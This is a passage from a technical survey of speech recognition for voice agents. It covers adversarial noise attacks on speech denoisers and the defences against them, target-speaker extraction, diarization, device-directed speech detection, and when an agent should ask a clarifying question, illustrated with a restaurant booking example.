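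### Noise removal as a new target

Operators often clean speech with a neural network before recognition, but that network can also be attacked. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* describes noise, computed with full access to the programs, that made four open noise-removal programs output gibberish. The attack worked even when the original recording had almost no background sound. In a listening test of three of the programs, people could transcribe a fair share of the attacked recordings before cleaning but almost none of the words afterwards. A recogniser would therefore have received more intelligible speech if the audio had not been cleaned.

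The attack needs the program's weights and works best on one known utterance. Noise computed on one design failed on the others, and a universal signal that listeners could not hear did little damage. The researchers tested room acoustics only in simulation. They suggest that switching at random between several programs could make attacks harder.

Adding random noise before cleaning gave partial protection, but only at levels that also harmed normal performance. The attacker in that test did not know about the added noise, so the protection may be weaker against an attacker who does.

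Makarov and colleagues set themselves a harder goal in 2025, which was to make the cleaned speech say a different sentence. They attacked 100 recordings and had Whisper transcribe the output. The error rates here use the attacker's sentence as the correct text, so a lower rate means a more successful attack:

| Type of noise-removal program | Error rate against the attacker's sentence | Noisy speech relative to the added noise |
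|---|---|---|
| Predicts clean speech directly | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| Predicts a mask to apply to the recording | 23% | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion model | 80% | 7.9 dB |

Although the added noise was louder, the diffusion model resisted best, partly because it draws new random numbers each time it runs. When Makarov and colleagues fixed those numbers in advance and removed the loudness limit, the error rate against the attacker's sentence fell from 47% to 27%, meaning the transcripts came closer to what the attacker wanted. This result supports AudioPure's use of randomness, though the user's own words may have been damaged even when the attacker's sentence did not appear.

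### Costs in accuracy and delay

A defence can introduce errors on any request, and most requests involve no attack. On English audiobooks without an attack, Whisper-small had an error rate of 4.8%, and the defences tested raised it by up to 2.0 percentage points. Voting barely raised it but did little against most attacks.

| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Extra work for each request |
|---|---|---|
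| Training with ordinary noise | Error rate between 1.4 points lower and 0.8 higher in four designs | None |
| Adversarial training | About 1 point more errors for Whisper-small, 4 for Nafez and colleagues' copies | None, but training is much slower |
| *WaveGuard* | None if it only flags recordings, apart from false alarms | A second transcription and 0.001–0.78 seconds of processing |
| AudioPure | 3 points fewer digits right, 1.4 points more errors for Whisper-small | Several passes through a diffusion model |
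| Randomised smoothing | Large, about 45% of digits right | Many transcriptions, and 100,000 noisy copies to certify a digit |

*WaveGuard* reports times from an ordinary processor, on which DeepSpeech itself took 2.5 seconds. The defence's two transcriptions can run at the same time. Rebuilding speech from frequency bands, the strongest alteration, took 0.57 seconds, which could add a noticeable pause to every turn of a phone call unless the software ran faster or started before the caller had finished speaking.

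Small average losses may also hide larger ones for particular speakers. All the clean-speech figures for Whisper-small come from people reading books aloud. A filter or purifier that worsens recognition by two points for these readers could worsen it more for someone with an unfamiliar accent or a poor microphone, and none of these studies measured that.

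## How systems handle a second voice

Suppose a caller tells a restaurant's voice agent "a table for two at eight, please", and a companion says "four" just after "two". Noise removal is little help here, because "four" is ordinary speech and would make sense in the request. The system can instead extract the caller's voice and discard the rest, transcribe both people and label who said what, judge whether each remark was meant for it, or ask the caller before booking anything.

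### Extracting one speaker

Target-speaker extraction usually relies on a short sample of the user's voice, recorded in advance. One network, the speaker encoder, turns the sample into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Another network uses those numbers to extract the matching voice from the mixture and passes the result to the recogniser, ideally without the other speaker's words.

When extraction fails, it typically picks out the wrong speaker. *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) points out that average scores can hide such cases and that the output can still be clean and intelligible. The recogniser then produces a good transcript of the wrong person's speech.

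Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction*, measured how often a system meant to extract one speaker's voice extracts the other speaker's instead. They mixed recordings of pairs of audiobook readers and gave the system a clean sample of the reader it was meant to extract. It extracted the wrong reader's voice in 6.87% of the mixtures without noise and 18.95% of those with noise.

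To reduce these errors, they extracted the voice five times, using the full sample, three short excerpts from it and a second extractor that compares the sample with the mixture in finer detail. A speaker encoder $F$ then compared each output $c$ with the stored sample $r$, and the software kept the closest match:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(F(c),\,F(r)\big)$$

The share of wrong readers fell to 0.75% without noise and 10.46% with it. The selection step almost never spoiled a clearly correct extraction.

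The team also tested a language model that generates the user's speech anew instead of filtering the mixture. Whisper large-v3 transcribed all the outputs, and the researchers compared the results with its transcripts of the original, unmixed readings:

| Method | Word error rate, no noise | Word error rate, noise | Words closer to the other reader's, noise | Voice closer to the other reader's, noise |
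|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 11.4% | 39.9% | 18.8% | 18.2% |
| Best of five extractions | 7.0% | 30.7% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| Generated speech | 9.0% | 46.7% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| Generated speech, guided by the best of five | 8.0% | 42.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

The third row shows errors in which the generated speech had a voice closer to the right reader's but words closer to the other reader's. This happened in at least 11% of the noisy mixtures. A check that compares only voices would accept "a table for four" in the user's own voice. Some of these cases may be Whisper's mistakes, and Meng and colleagues warn against relying on its error rates alone. The generated speech also scored higher on DNSMOS than the filtered speech (3.49 against 3.03 for ordinary extraction in noise), so sound quality is also a poor guide to these errors.

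The experiment shows how often extraction goes wrong. It doesn't include the error rate on the unprocessed mixtures, so it can't show how much extraction helps a recogniser.

#### Using direction

With several microphones, software can select a direction instead of a voice. Suppose two microphones are 10 centimetres apart and the user sits straight in front of them, so that the user's voice reaches both at once. A voice from the side reaches the farther microphone about 0.29 milliseconds later. If the software adds the two signals, the user's voice doubles in amplitude. Relative to the user's voice, the side voice shrinks at frequency $f$ by the factor

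$$|\cos(\pi f\tau)|$$

where $\tau$ is the delay. At 1,700 hertz the factor is close to zero, but at 200 hertz it is 0.98, so the low part of the companion's voice gets through almost unchanged. More microphones and better filters help. They still can't separate two people who sit in the same direction, and a wall can reflect the companion's voice so that it arrives from the user's side.

*CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that provided both voice samples and recordings from several microphones. It was part of CHiME, a series in which research teams work on the same difficult recordings. Four people talked in a noisy, cafeteria-style room while smart glasses and hearing-aid microphones recorded them. The best systems made the speech substantially more intelligible to listeners than the organisers' baseline did, although the automatic scores did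 not reflect this. The competition aimed to help people with hearing loss, so its results don't show what a speech recogniser would gain.

A stored sample can also be a poor match for the speaker's current voice. *Challenges of Multi-Speaker Extraction for Real Conversational Speech Enhancement* (2026) used the same recordings and found that extraction got worse as the sample differed more from how the person sounded in conversation. People often record samples by reading aloud, which sounds different from chatting. The voice of someone who recorded a sample quietly at home and now has to shout in a restaurant would probably be even harder to extract.

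#### When extraction makes recognition worse

The *MS-Bench* results suggest that extraction is more likely to follow the wrong person when the voices are similar, so two sisters at a table may be harder to separate than a man and a woman.

Extraction may also damage speech when nobody else is talking. Meng and colleagues' test did not cover this case because every mixture contained two voices. There is some reason to worry, since one noise-removal program in de Oliveira and colleagues' test lowered Whisper's word accuracy by about 7 points.

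Even slight damage matters if second voices are rare. Suppose a second voice is present in 10% of requests, and extraction lowers the error rate by 20 points there but raises it by 3 points everywhere else. The average then gets worse:

$$0.1\times(-20)+0.9\times 3 = +0.7\ \text{points}$$

An operator could run extraction only when a detector finds a second voice, but then a missed "four" would go straight to the recogniser.

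### Transcribing everyone

A system that keeps both voices has to work out who spoke when, which researchers call diarization. *DiCoW* (2025) describes a version of Whisper that uses this information to transcribe one person at a time. For each moment, a diarization program estimates the probability $d_u$ that the user is talking and $d_c$ that the companion is. With two people, this gives four cases:

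$$p_{\text{silence}}=(1-d_u)(1-d_c)\qquad p_{\text{user}}=d_u(1-d_c)$$
$$p_{\text{companion}}=(1-d_u)\,d_c\qquad p_{\text{both}}=d_u\,d_c$$

Whisper's encoder then adjusts its internal values differently for each case. To transcribe the companion, the system swaps the roles and runs again.

The method breaks down if both people talk the whole time. The "both" probability is then always 1, whichever person the system is meant to transcribe, so the two runs receive the same instructions. *SE-DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching the recording for the stretch where the wanted person talks with the least overlap, and giving the encoder that stretch as an example of the voice. The user doesn't have to record a sample in advance, but the search has little speech to draw on if the wanted person says only one word, such as "four".

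They tested the system on audiobook speech in which the voices partly overlapped. These error rates also penalise words credited to the wrong speaker:

| People talking | Exact speaking times supplied | Speaking times estimated by software |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Two | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Three | 2.9% | 21.1% |

A second voice did little harm. With three people, most of the errors came from the diarization program, which can represent at most two people talking at once. Real conversation is harder to transcribe than overlapping audiobooks. On two collections of meetings recorded with a distant microphone, the error rates were 18.5% and 26.1% when the speaking times were estimated.

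#### One transcript for several people

Serialised output training trains a single decoder to transcribe all speakers into one text, with segments ordered by start time and labelled by speaker. For the restaurant call, the ideal output would assign "a table for two at eight, please" to one speaker and "four" to another.

Kocour, Karafiat and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Diarization-Conditioned Whisper for End-to-End Multi-Talker Speech Recognition*, compared this with transcribing each person separately. Both systems received the exact speaking times:

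| Recordings | Each person separately | Everyone in one text |
|---|---|---|
| One audiobook reader | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Two readers, starting together | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Three readers, starting together | 32.1% | 17.2% |
| Real meetings, four to eight people | 18.0% | 20.8% |

The one-reader recordings come from a harder part of the audiobook collection, so the lower error rate for two readers doesn't mean that overlap helps.

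Producing a single transcript worked better than separate transcription when the voices overlapped almost completely, perhaps because the decoder could use what it had already assigned to the other speaker. It did worse in real meetings, mainly because it attributed more words to the wrong speaker. Before a final training adjustment, these errors amounted to 11.0% of the words spoken, compared with 3.5% for separate transcription. In the restaurant example, such an error could attribute "four" to the user even if every word in the transcript were correct.

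#### Adding a camera

Lip movements can show which speaker to follow when the sound alone does not. Audio-only systems had error rates above 100% on the CHiME-9 recordings of several conversations in one room, while a system from Nguyen and colleagues that also used video had an error rate of 49.9%. Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026), in *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, lowered this to 33.7% on the same development recordings. Their system came second in the competition, 0.16 points behind the winner on the final test.

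This system's accuracy also depended heavily on how the recordings were divided. When a program first cut them into pieces where it judged the person to be talking, the error rate rose to 67.9%. Klement and colleagues attribute this to the length of the pieces, which were often under 5 seconds, whereas the model had trained on stretches of about 50 seconds. Even with long stretches and a camera, the system got about a third of the words wrong, and a restaurant's telephone agent would have to work without a camera.

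#### An early attempt with babble

In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments*, Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tried to make a recogniser more robust by training it to identify the speaker as well as the words. ("Adversarial" here means babble and distorted speech, not computed noise.) They combined the internal values of a small Whisper model with those of a speaker encoder and trained new layers to output both a transcript and one of 200 speaker names.

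The new model was tested against Whisper on 1,000 sentences mixed with eight-person babble. Whisper was better on clean speech, but its accuracy fell faster below a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 decibels. At −10 decibels, the new model had a character error rate of about 100% and Whisper about 300%. Neither transcript would be usable, and the new model's advantage was mainly that it didn't add large amounts of text that nobody had said.

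The researchers also trained a similar model without the speaker encoder. It beat the original Whisper in strong babble but did worse than the version with speaker identity, which supports their idea that identity information helps. But the full model also beat Whisper on severely distorted speech in which they say the voice was unrecognisable, so following a familiar voice can't explain that advantage. The test is now dated, and the later systems described above specify more clearly which speaker the recogniser should follow.

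### Deciding whether speech was meant for the device

Device-directed speech detection classifies each utterance as addressed to the assistant or not, which lets a user ask a follow-up question without repeating a wake word. According to *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), detectors have combined the sound of the utterance, its words and signals from the recogniser's decoder. The decoder signals are useful because decoding confidence may be lower for a mumbled aside across the room than for a request spoken to the device.

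Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate. Raising the detector's threshold rejects more side talk but also more real requests, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies the same share of each. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* cites 5.2% for an early system by Mallidi and others and 6.5% for a 2024 system by Wagner and others that uses a language model. *SELMA* (2025) describes one model that handles wake words, device-directed speech and transcription, and reports that it outperforms systems built for each task.

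Even with an equal error rate of 5.2%, about half of what an assistant responds to could be side talk, because most talk at a dinner table is not for the device. Suppose an assistant without a wake word picks up 100 utterances and only five are addressed to it. It accepts about 4.7 of those five and about 4.9 of the other 95. To reduce responses to side talk, a developer would have to set a stricter threshold, which would make the assistant miss more requests.

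The companion may be saying "four" to correct the user, not to address the agent. Even a perfect detector would then label the word as side talk, and the agent would drop it, although it may be the most important word in the call.

#### Telling a model what to ignore

A developer can also state the rule in an instruction. *Listen, Pause, and Reason* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that background sound lowered an audio model's accuracy on questions about recordings, and that explicitly instructing the model to ignore it recovered much of the loss. The model could apparently separate the two sources better than its answers without the instruction suggested.

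That result is more encouraging than the one from Hou and colleagues, whose long instruction barely helped. The two studies used different questions and sounds, so the wording of the instructions alone may not explain the difference. A second person is also harder to exclude by instruction than rain or music. An instruction to ignore a companion works only if the model can identify which words are the companion's. The model that Lee and colleagues instructed still ran the two people's words together when it was supposed to use the second speaker's remark.

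Asking a model to check its own answer is risky for the same reason. On 9,584 questions, one round of review raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' starting model, Qwen2-Audio, from 49.2% to 54.2%. But it also changed 2,133 right answers to wrong ones, 45% of those the model had first got right. After training on descriptions of background sounds and speakers, the model scored 89.5% and changed only 11 right answers to wrong ones. The questions came from the training collection, so accuracy on new recordings would probably be lower.

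### Asking before acting

The agent can instead ask the user. This is worth doing when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the question:

$$r\,p\,C > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the planned action is wrong, $C$ the time lost to a wrong action, $c$ the time taken by asking and $r$ the share of errors that asking corrects. Suppose a wrong booking takes ten minutes to sort out and a question takes five seconds. If asking always worked, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error exceeded 0.8%. Ray and Barres found that agents corrected only 24–37% of wrong items after checking them. With $r$ at 0.3, the threshold rises to 2.8%. The chance of mishearing a number in a noisy restaurant could still easily exceed that.

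The wording of the question affects $r$. "Could you repeat that?" prompts the user to say the whole sentence again, and it may be interrupted again. "Is that for two or for four?" takes one word to answer and shows the user that the agent picked up both numbers. Ivry and colleagues suggest a similar change for their delivery agent, which would ask only for the street number instead of the whole instruction. They propose testing whether this change leads to more completed orders or saves the user time.

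They also insist on distinguishing between asking for clarification and acting correctly on the answer. An agent can ask the right question, receive the answer "two" and still book for four. Noise may also cover the reply, or the companion may answer too, so a test that disturbs only the first request will make asking look more reliable than it is.

Agents often fail because they don't ask for missing information. Ivry and colleagues cite a benchmark called *Pardon?*, in which models could answer questions correctly but failed to ask when essential information was missing. Extraction can make this worse. If the system removes "four" before the input reaches the language model, "a table for two at eight" looks complete and the agent has no reason to ask.

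### Whether the companion has a say

The correct booking depends on facts about the two people that may not be in the recording. Perhaps another couple is joining them and the companion is correcting the number. Perhaps the companion is telling a child the answer to a sum. Even if every part of the system works as designed, the outcome differs:

| Response | The companion is correcting the booking | The companion is talking to a child |
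|---|---|---|
| Extract the user's voice | Books for two, wrongly | Books for two, correctly |
| Transcribe both with labels | Can book for four or ask | Can book for two or ask |
| Keep only speech meant for the device | Books for two, wrongly, if the companion spoke to the user | Books for two, correctly |
| Ask "two or four?" | Books for four after one question | Books for two after an unnecessary question |

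An ordinary transcript can't show whether the words came from one speaker or two. It might read "a table for two four at eight, please", which looks like one person changing their mind. "Four" also sounds the same as "for", so the recogniser might write "a table for two for eight", which is plausible but loses the number four.

Labels remove the first confusion, but the labelled text is the same whether the companion was correcting the user or helping a child. Tone, a turn of the head or something said a minute earlier might distinguish the two. Klement and colleagues' system uses a language model to group people into conversations by comparing their topics, which worked very well on six-minute recordings. A lone "four" has no clear topic, so the system would have to rely on timing instead.

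Being part of the conversation does not give someone the right to decide. When a user books a table, a dinner companion can reasonably correct the size of the party. But if the user tells a banking agent to transfer two hundred pounds and the companion says "four", the agent should not send four hundred without the account holder's agreement.

People also disagree about what they want from an assistant. Lee and colleagues collected 400 ratings of reference answers that followed the team's rules for interruptions. People said they would be satisfied with about 65% of these answers and dissatisfied with about 30%, so the team let developers replace the rules with their own. A restaurant could tell its agent to ask for clarification whenever a second voice gives a different number, while a bank could require the account holder to repeat the amount.
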